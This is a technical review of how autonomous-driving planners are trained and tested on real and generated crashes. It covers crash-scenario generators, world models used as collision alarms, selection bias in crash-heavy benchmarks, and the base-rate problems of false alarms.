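Some newer tests drop the weights and try to generate many realistic crashes. Peng and colleagues built CrashSim, which turns ordinary scenes from the nuScenes dataset into dangerous ones. A model that interprets images and text picks a nearby vehicle that could plausibly become a hazard. CrashSim then searches a library of crashes and near misses, reconstructed from the SHRP 2 study, for one that resembles the scene. A traffic generator creates new paths for the surrounding vehicles and makes the chosen vehicle follow the movements and timing of the real event.

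The library matters because earlier generators often make the other driver race into a collision without reacting. In the real crashes that Peng and colleagues analysed, emergency responses such as hard braking made up 32% of the sequence of events, compared with 22% for CrashSim and 12% for CrashSim without the library search. The generated drivers therefore still react less than real ones.

The mix of crash types was closer to reality. Peng and colleagues measured a total variation distance of 0.093 from the real mix, so about 9% of the generated crashes would have to change category to match it. But a matching mix doesn't show how often crashes happen, because a set can have the right share of rear-end crashes whether real drivers have one every thousand miles or every million.

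Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near misses, and tested five planners on it. The best and worst planners' normalised scores differed by 0.08 in ordinary nuScenes driving and by 0.58 on nuCrash. The learned planners mainly had more severe collisions, while the rule-based ones drove less smoothly or completed less of their routes.

The scenarios are also a flawed test because CrashSim generated them around the ego vehicle's recorded path, and the planner under test may drive differently. Suppose the recorded ego vehicle is 30 metres from a junction, travelling at 10 metres per second, and another car reaches the junction at the same moment as it does. A planner that drives at 8 metres per second arrives 0.75 seconds later and may pass behind the other car without having detected it. Repeating each scenario with slightly different timing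 would help distinguish planners that avoid collisions by skill from those that avoid them by luck. Peng and colleagues list more reactive surrounding traffic as future work.

Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, start from a safe recording and look for the road user whose behaviour kept it safe, such as a driver who waited at a side road. When two paths cross, they calculate a danger score for each candidate:

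relative speed / (difference in arrival times + 0.5)

A car with a relative speed of 10 metres per second scores 5 if it would reach the crossing point 1.5 seconds after the ego vehicle, and 10 if it would arrive 0.5 seconds after. CounterScene changes the path of the highest-scoring road user so that it arrives at the same time as the ego vehicle, and lets the others react.

Jing and colleagues tried this on 100 nuScenes scenes. Averaged over 8 to 10 seconds of simulation, 22.7% of the scenes ended in a collision, compared with 12.3% for CCDiff, which they treat as the strongest alternative. STRIVE reached 15.3%, but its paths strayed further from the recordings. Staying close to the recording is only partial evidence of realism, because a recording of a driver who waited can't show how that driver would have pulled out.

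These percentages measure how well a generator creates danger. Jing and colleagues ran each method 16 times on every scene and kept the most dangerous result. If every run had the same independent chance of a collision, a rate of 22.7% after picking the worst of 16 would correspond to about 1.6% per run. The choice of scenes also affects the percentages. On a second dataset, nuPlan, they left out low-risk scenes such as queues, and CounterScene and CCDiff each caused collisions in 40.2% of scenes within seven seconds.

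### Avoidable and unavoidable collisions

A planner can collide in a reconstructed or generated crash without having made a mistake. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second, needs half a second to react, and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 23.6 metres to stop. If a car pulls out and blocks the road 30 metres ahead, a good planner can stop in time. If the car pulls out 20 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, no planner can avoid a collision with those brakes and that reaction time.

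Counting avoidable and unavoidable crashes together makes a good planner look poor. Suppose 60 of 100 reconstructed crashes are avoidable, and a planner avoids 54 of them. Its collision rate is 46%, but it failed in only 6 of the 60 avoidable cases. An engineer can identify these cases by searching each scenario for a path the car could physically follow without hitting anything. Which crashes count as avoidable depends on how the simulator makes other drivers react.

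Unavoidable crashes can still help distinguish between planners if the test records impact speed. In the 20-metre case, a planner that brakes as soon as it can hits the car at about 7 metres per second. One that never brakes hits it at 15 metres per second, with 4.5 times the energy. These crashes are also a simple test of a risk estimate, which should put the probability of a collision close to 100% for every available action. But a set of only these crashes can't establish calibration, because a model that always predicted a crash would get every one right.

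Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on how long before impact the test begins. Almost nothing can prevent the crash if the test starts half a second before impact, but with five seconds, a planner could slow down for a blocked view and avoid the emergency. An earlier start therefore lets the test measure the benefit of cautious driving. It also gives the other drivers more time to behave differently than they did in the original crash, so the simulation relies more heavily on its traffic model.

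The result also depends on which driver the planner replaces. If one driver ran a red light and hit another, a planner replacing the driver at fault avoids the crash just by stopping at the light. Replacing the other driver tests whether the planner can cope with someone else's mistake. A high success rate in the first role is weak evidence of how well the planner would do in the second.

### What crash-heavy tests measure

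SafeBench shows how much a test's results can differ from the risk on the road when its designers select for crashes. Xu and colleagues used four methods to generate 3,140 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, based on eight types of situation that often lead to crashes. They ran four driving systems on all of them and kept the 2,352 scenarios in which at least two systems crashed. The table gives the collision rate for each method's scenarios.

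| Generation method | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | 48.9% | 78.9% |
| AdvSim | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 67.0% | 77.3% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 73.4% | 81.1% |

The selection does the opposite of outcome filtering by removing safe endings and keeping crashes. It also reduces the largest difference between the methods' rates from 24.5 percentage points to less than 4.

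Xu and colleagues then scored the same four systems on the scenarios that those systems had helped to select. If at least two of the four systems crash in every selected scenario, their average collision rate in the selection runs must be at least 50%, however good they are. The later rates of 60% to 83% reported for three of the systems are partly a result of this selection rule. A system that played no part in the selection would have an advantage in a comparison with them.

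The test is still useful for finding weaknesses. Of the four systems, SAC had the best overall score in ordinary driving, at 0.833, but the worst in the selected scenarios, at 0.497. PPO scored 0.819 in ordinary driving and did best in the selected scenarios, at 0.622. An engineer who looked only at ordinary driving would probably have chosen SAC.

To turn results like these into a road risk, an engineer has to know how often each situation occurs on the road. Suppose planner A crashes in 10% of dangerous cut-ins and 40% of encounters with red-light runners, while planner B has these two rates reversed. In a test with equal numbers of each situation, both crash 25% of the time. If a million miles of driving contain 20 such cut-ins and one red-light runner, A would crash 2.4 times on average and B 8.1 times.

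### CATPlan's collision alarm

In *CATPlan*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) directly tested collision estimates from a small network they added to two existing planners, UniAD and VAD. The network uses the planner's internal signals about its planned path and other road users to estimate whether that path will lead to a collision.

On real nuScenes recordings, a threshold that caught half of the collisions had a precision (the share of alarms that were correct) of 45.6% with VAD and 31.3% with UniAD. Precision was 67.5% in NeuroNCAP, a simulator of dangerous scenarios, but 46% of the test cases there were collisions.

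Xiong and colleagues counted a nuScenes "collision" whenever a planned path came within a set safety distance of where another road user went in the recording, even though no crash took place. This is a clever way to use the planner's own mistakes as examples of bad actions in safe recordings. But the other road users can't react to the planned path, so some labels will be wrong because a real driver would have braked or swerved.

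These events were also far more common than real crashes, at about 6% of VAD's test cases. In 10,000 plans, roughly 618 would count as collisions. The alarm would catch 309 of them and go off wrongly about 369 times, or in 3.9% of safe plans. If collisions occurred in only one plan in 10,000 and these rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 800 would be correct. The network would still be useful for choosing recordings to review, but a car that braked hard at every alarm would be dangerous.

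The network's output is also hard to use as a probability. During training on nuScenes, Xiong and colleagues divided the safe plans into four groups and combined each with all the collisions, which raised the collisions' share to about a quarter. They also gave the collisions extra weight. These changes help the network detect collisions but tend to push its estimates too high. The paper reports AUROC and several forms of precision, which measure how well the network ranks plans. They don't measure whether plans given an 85% chance of collision actually collide 85% of the time.

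Xiong and colleagues found another reason to distrust held-out data. In the simulator, the network's results were nearly perfect when training and test cases came from the same recording, even if the type of danger was different. On recordings it hadn't trained on, its AUROC was 70.6%, where 50% is guessing. A random split of one dataset can therefore make a collision detector look much better than it is, because the detector recognises the street.

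The network had no way to predict some collisions. In one simulated case, UniAD failed to detect a bus in front of the ego vehicle. The planner had no internal signal for the bus, so the network rated the plan as safe.

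## Ways to correct the bias, and the risk of overcorrecting

Outcome filtering has the most direct remedy. A company that kept the crash records it filtered out can put them back, and one that lost them but knows the retention rates can apply the prior correction. Neither method helps with rarity or missing actions, because those collisions and actions were never in the records. For these, researchers have added crash videos, simulated bad driving and generated collisions, or kept the planner close to what recorded drivers did. Adding dangerous examples to the training data can also make a system expect danger far too often.

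### Real crash footage

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* trains its neutral world model on 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 ordinary clips from dashcams, plus 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes. Crash footage mainly compensates for how rarely crashes happen. At the SHRP 2 study's rate of about one crash per 23,000 miles, a fleet would need to drive roughly 140 million miles to record as many crashes.

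The footage can also stand in for crashes filtered out of other datasets, and it adds some actions that careful drivers avoid, such as braking late. But each video shows only one action and its result. If a driver hits a crossing van, no clip shows what would have happened if the driver had braked a second earlier.

The researchers also changed what the model learns from each frame. The usual training error counts every part of the picture equally, so road, sky and buildings dominate it, while the car about to cause a crash may fill only a small area. In the second of two training stages, the error at each location therefore gets a weight:

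weight = 1 + *q* × *A*

*A* is large where a surrounding road user appears and close to zero elsewhere, and *q* is 1 if road users' positions are available for that frame and 0 if not. The background keeps its weight of 1, so the model still has to learn to draw it. With the extra weight, generated road users, especially pedestrians, followed prescribed paths more closely. The researchers don't report how much the extra weight adds to collision recall.

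### Choosing actions with the neutral model

To test whether better crash prediction leads to better decisions, the researchers took 200 NAVSIM scenes in which one planner's path scored above 0.9 and another's scored below 0.2. Each planner had the better path in half the scenes. The world model generated one video per path, and a reward formula picked a path from the videos.

| How the path was chosen | Average driving score |
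|---|---|
| Vista's videos | 0.637 |
| Neutral model's videos | 0.783 |
| Always the better path | 0.959 |

Since the bad paths average somewhere between 0 and 0.2, these scores imply that the neutral model picked the better path in roughly 77–82% of scenes and Vista in 58–66%, compared with 50% for random guessing. With 200 scenes, the difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance. The reward formula measures the distance to other road users but doesn't check whether the car stays on the road, and leaving the road also counts as a failure in NAVSIM. Better collision prediction alone may therefore not close the remaining gap.

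The researchers also recorded six trials with a research van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart. They picked ten moments from each trial, five before the dummy started to cross and five during the crossing. At each moment the world model had to choose between continuing and braking, and its choice counted as correct if it matched what the van's safety operator had done.

| World model | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
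|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 (100%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Neutral model | 27 of 30 (90%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |

Vista did only a little better than a system that always kept going, which would score 100% and 0%. The neutral model made three mistakes, each time braking early at the last moment before the dummy moved. Each trial has only one such moment, so the model braked early in three of the six trials.

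Five moments from one approach are far from independent tests. If each trial is counted once, six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61%. The van was also travelling at only 2 to 4 metres per second, and the operator drove throughout, so the model's outputs never affected what happened next.

The method was also too slow to drive the van. One video takes about 23 seconds to generate, during which the van would cover about 70 metres at 3 metres per second, and each decision needs at least two videos. For now, the method is better suited to reviewing recordings than to driving.

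### Simulated bad driving

ReSim, a world model by Yang and colleagues, addresses actions missing from training data. They trained it on about 4 million clips from online driving videos, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator. About half of the CARLA clips, or roughly 1% of all the clips, show hazardous driving.

Each hazardous clip starts with a competent rule-based planner driving for one second, and then a program takes over for four seconds. The program might turn the wheel, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and accelerate into the car ahead. It doesn't wait until a dangerous action looks likely to succeed, so its choices don't depend on the hidden cues that human drivers act on.

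During training, ReSim always receives the ego path with each CARLA clip. Yang and colleagues explain that a model can't infer a sudden swerve from the earlier footage, and that training on such swerves without the path could interfere with learning normal driving. ReSim can therefore learn what follows a swerve without also learning that cars often swerve. But the consequences it learns still depend on how CARLA's other cars respond.

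Yang and colleagues tested how well ReSim follows a path, using 540 clips from Waymo's public dataset that it hadn't trained on. They gave it the human driver's path and estimated from the generated video where the car had gone. The average path error was 1.18 without the simulated clips in training and 0.86 with them. Because the estimates are imperfect, even real footage had an error of 0.58. The simulated clips therefore removed about half of the error above that level.

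That test covers only good driving. For bad driving, 15 people answered 40 questions each, comparing videos from ReSim, Vista and a version of ReSim without simulated clips. ReSim got the most votes for both realism and following the path. Viewers can judge whether the car swerved as instructed more easily than whether it would really have hit the cyclist.

Yang and colleagues also needed to score the videos to choose between paths. CARLA takes points off for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and driving unreasonably slowly, so they trained a reward model to predict this score from simulated video. They built the model on a general-purpose image network, which they left unchanged to help the model work on realistic footage too. They then tested it on 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two planners failed and the other succeeded.

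| How the path was chosen | Average driving score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always the same planner | 47.7 or 47.2 |
| Vista and its own reward | 59.2 |
| Average of the two paths | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulated clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Always the better path | 94.2 |

The scores imply that ReSim chose the better path in about 79% of scenes, compared with 74% for the version without simulated clips. The difference is about 14 scenes out of 300, which could be chance. The ablation also removes simulated data only from the video model, so it doesn't measure what the simulator contributed through the reward model. The version without those clips already had most of the improvement over Vista. ReSim is also slower than the neutral model, taking two minutes to generate four seconds of video.

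### Generated collisions with a way out

A crash recording is a poor demonstration for a planner because it doesn't show what the driver should have done. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, addressed this by generating collisions and scoring many possible escape manoeuvres for each. The generated collisions compensate for the scarcity of recorded ones, and the scores give the planner information about manoeuvres that nobody demonstrated.

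The program CollisionGen uses a language model to turn a written description of a crash into positions, speeds and manoeuvres, which a traffic generator uses to create the scene. Of 53,510 generated scenes, 2,268 contained a collision in which the vehicles kept reasonably close to their lanes. The researchers then tried a library of typical human paths in each of these scenes and kept the 1,902 in which at least one path avoided a crash.

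Wang and colleagues' training method, SafeFusion, teaches a planner to predict a simulator's scores for the paths in the library. They dropped imitation entirely and mixed batches of collision scenes with batches of ordinary driving. The table gives average driving scores on 200 generated collision scenes and 136 ordinary ones.

| Training | Collision scenes | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner, with imitation | 0.266 | 0.831 |
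| Without imitation | 0.336 | 0.833 |
| SafeFusion, 15 ordinary batches per collision batch | 0.404 | 0.835 |
| SafeFusion, 10 per collision batch | 0.415 | 0.832 |
| SafeFusion, 5 per collision batch | 0.411 | 0.802 |

Wang and colleagues report the rise from 0.266 to 0.415 as a 56% improvement. Nearly half of it came from dropping imitation, before the planner had seen any collision scenes. The rest came from the new data and is still substantial, although the same generator produced both the training and test collisions. In a separate test on ordinary scenes that the original planner had failed, the score rose from 0.264 to 0.400. Some of that gain probably comes from how the scenes were selected, because almost any different planner would do better on scenes the original had failed.

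The last row shows a clear case of overcorrection. With one collision batch for every five ordinary ones, the planner did no better in collision scenes than with one for every ten. In ordinary traffic, it made less progress, and its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 0.980 to 0.967.

Discarding the unavoidable crashes has the same drawback as SimScale's filter, because it leaves only scenes where a crash can be avoided. This does little harm when the planner only has to rank paths, but the planner's scores would be too optimistic as risk estimates.

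### Crash-grounded training

Another way to prepare a planner for dangerous drivers is to train it against them in a simulator. This mainly addresses the rarity of dangerous behaviour by other drivers. Making the simulated drivers dangerous in a realistic way is difficult. Programs that search only for the most threatening path tend to produce cars that aim straight at the ego vehicle.

In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) extracted the approximate paths of 385 road users from 144 crashes filmed by roadside cameras. They used these paths and a large set of ordinary recordings to train a network that places similar behaviour close together and separates safe from unsafe behaviour. To create a dangerous driver, their program generates 32 possible paths, keeps the six that come closest to the ego vehicle, and picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour.

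They added this step to two existing generators, CAT and SEAL, and trained planners with reinforcement learning. The results are averages over seven kinds of test, from ordinary traffic to hostile drivers.

| Dangerous drivers in training | Success | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with crash grounding | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
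| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with crash grounding | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

Training against CAT's drivers cut crashes by more than ten percentage points, but the planner also left the road more often, which cancelled nearly all of the benefit. In one example, Stoler and colleagues show a SEAL-trained planner overreacting to a merging car and hitting a third vehicle. More realistic opponents reduced this overreaction but barely changed the crash rate, so the reported average improvement of 9.2% comes mostly from the planner staying on the road.

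That 9.2% is a relative figure, equal to three or four percentage points. All the planners also drove poorly. Even the best succeeded in only 55.5% of ordinary scenes, while replaying the recorded human's path succeeded in all of them. Overreaction might be less of a problem for a planner that can already stay on the road.

### Staying close to recorded actions

The remedies described so far add dangerous examples to the training data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) argue that a planner can do well without these examples if it avoids actions the data don't cover.

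In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from fixed recordings and can't try anything itself. Many such methods are deliberately pessimistic, which means that they assume the worst about actions with little or no data. One method that Li and colleagues use subtracts a penalty proportional to

1/√*n*(*s*, *a*)

where *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the data contain action *a* in situation *s*. In the earlier example of cut-ins under 10 metres, drivers braked promptly 900 times, braked late 12 times and never held their speed. The penalty is then 1/30 for prompt braking and about 1/3.5 for late braking, and holding speed gets the worst value the method allows. The planner brakes promptly, even though the data contain no collisions.

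Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a grid that contains lava and a key, which is the goal. Recorded attempts that touched the lava ended early, while the others ran to full length. The pessimistic program treats whatever follows an early ending as the worst possible outcome, so it chooses actions that lead to long recordings. It reached the key even when the researchers set every reward to zero, chose the rewards at random or reversed them. A program that imitated the same recordings failed.

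Something similar could work with test vehicles. Suppose a recording stops whenever a safety operator takes over. A planner that imitates the recordings may copy the driving that led to the takeover and then have no data to follow. A pessimistic planner looks further ahead and avoids that driving, because the recordings that begin that way end early. If the recordings continue through the operator's rescue, the planner loses this warning because the same driving appears to end safely.

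Li and colleagues also prove that the method can work in general, provided that the program is pessimistic enough, the data include the situations the best policy would encounter and the actions it would take, and staying within the data leads to good results. They show the effect on dozens of datasets for simulated robot tasks, but not in traffic.

The proof also assumes that the recorded outcomes of each action are a fair sample of its real outcomes. Outcome filtering breaks this assumption. In the earlier example of merging in front of a van, filtering left 9,310 safe merges and 10 collisions. With that many records, the penalty for merging is tiny, so a pessimistic planner would merge as readily as any other. Hidden cues cause the same problem, because a driver who merges only when others look willing to yield leaves many safe examples of merging.

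### When another driver creates the danger

A pessimistic planner can stay within its training data only while other road users behave as they did in that data. Suppose a log contains 50,000 crossings at green lights, and no cross traffic ran the red light in any of them. Driving through on green is then well supported and carries almost no penalty. If a car does run the red light, the ego vehicle is in a situation with no recorded actions. Braking, swerving and continuing all get the same worst-case value, so pessimism can't be used to choose between them.

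The planner does get some protection from imitating human drivers. If they slowed down at junctions with a blocked view, it will too, and that may leave it enough time to stop. But once the emergency has begun, it needs something from outside the log, such as the physics of braking or training on generated collisions like SafeFusion's.

Pessimism can also conflict with the other remedies. Li and colleagues warn that broader data make a program more sensitive to mistakes in the rewards, and that the bias in a dataset can be contrary to what its user wants. Suppose an engineer adds thousands of dashcam crashes to a log of careful driving. Late braking becomes common in the data, so pessimism penalizes it less. The planner can still learn to avoid the crashes if they are labeled correctly, but if the labels are missing or wrong, the new data have removed the main reason the planner was safe.

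### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a car uses a world model as a collision alarm, and one in 1,000 moments of driving comes just before a collision, or 100 in every 100,000. The neutral model's recall was 86% half a second before impact, and its false collision rate was 8% on ordinary dashcam clips and at most 1% on nuScenes.

| False collision rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
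|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 86 | 7,992 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 86 | 999 | 7.9% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 100 | 46% |

Most alarms are false because safe moments far outnumber unsafe ones. Improving recall hardly helps, since even with perfect recall, only 1.2% of alarms would be correct at a false collision rate of 8%.

A rate of one collision per 1,000 moments is also far too high for real traffic. At the SHRP 2 crash rate and an average speed of 30 miles per hour, a crash happens about once every 760 hours, or once in roughly 680,000 four-second clips. If a system raised false alarms on 1% of safe clips, about one alarm in 8,000 would be correct, and a false alarm would occur every seven minutes on average. At 8%, one would occur every 50 seconds.

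The tests of choosing between paths couldn't reveal this problem because one of the two paths was always bad in both sets of NAVSIM scenes. If bad paths meant collisions, an alarm with 86% recall and an 8% false collision rate would be correct about 91% of the time. The same model can therefore choose well between two paths when one is known to be bad, but still be a terrible alarm in ordinary traffic.

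Testing for a low enough false collision rate takes many more clips than researchers have used so far. If one moment in 1,000 precedes a collision, the rate must be below 0.086% for most alarms to be correct. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 safe clips without a single false collision, compared with the 150 used in the neutral model's test.

### The share of crashes in training

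Crashes made up about 41% of the neutral model's training samples. This share is useful for learning what crashes look like, but it doesn't reflect how often they happen. If a classifier trained on the same mixture took its crash rate from the training set, it would greatly overestimate the probability of a crash.

The prior correction shows how much the classifier overstates the risk of a crash. Crashes make up 41% of the training examples, so the odds of a crash in training are 0.41/0.59, or about 0.69. If one moment in 1,000 precedes a collision, the true odds are about 0.001, so an engineer has to divide the classifier's odds by roughly 700. A predicted risk of 90% then becomes 1.3%, and one of 50% becomes 0.14%.

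Even this correction assumes that the crash clips and safe clips are each representative. In the neutral model's training set, about 80% of the dashcam samples show a crash, while the nuScenes samples show routine driving. A model could therefore use the look of the footage to predict a crash, although the test on safe dashcam clips suggests that the neutral model doesn't rely on this alone. Its false collision rate on a new vehicle may still depend on whether that vehicle's footage looks more like the dashcam or the nuScenes samples, so engineers should measure the rate again for each camera.

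### What needless braking costs

False alarms matter because the planner acts on them, and the neutral model's reward formula can count a false alarm more than once. If the video of the car continuing shows it passing within half a metre of another road user, the safety factor falls to 0.5 or less and the time-to-collision score usually falls too. The formula also switches from rewarding progress to rewarding slow driving. In one dummy trial where the prediction was correct, continuing scored 0.06 and braking 0.98. A false prediction could favour braking just as strongly.

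Braking for no reason delays passengers, makes them uncomfortable, and can cause a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 15 metres behind it are both travelling at 15 metres per second. The ego vehicle brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking just as hard. The car behind hits the ego vehicle at about 10 metres per second. If the ego vehicle had slowed at 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind would have had ample room to stop.

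These crashes could easily outnumber the ones the alarm prevents. A false collision rate of 1% means about nine false alarms an hour. If one hard stop in 1,000 led to a rear-end collision, the car would be rear-ended about every 110 hours, seven times the crash rate in SHRP 2. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but even one in 10,000 would add a collision about every 1,100 hours.

An alarm that is usually false can still be useful if the response is mild. In the earlier merge example, the penalty was 1,000 units for a collision and 5 for waiting for the next gap. If an alarm has a 1.1% chance of being correct, the expected penalty for ignoring it is about 11 units, so waiting to prevent the collision is worthwhile, but a hard stop with a penalty of 50 units isn't. At the SHRP 2 crash rate and the same 8% false collision rate, only about one alarm in 63,000 would be correct. The expected penalty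 for ignoring an alarm then falls to about 0.016 units, and even slowing down would be worse than ignoring it.

An alarm is more likely to be correct when other evidence already suggests danger. With 86% recall and an 8% false collision rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a collision by about 11. If the gap and closing speed already put the risk at 10%, an alarm raises it to about 54%, which is enough to justify braking hard. This assumes that the false collision rate is no higher in tense situations than in calm ones. A test on near misses could check that assumption.
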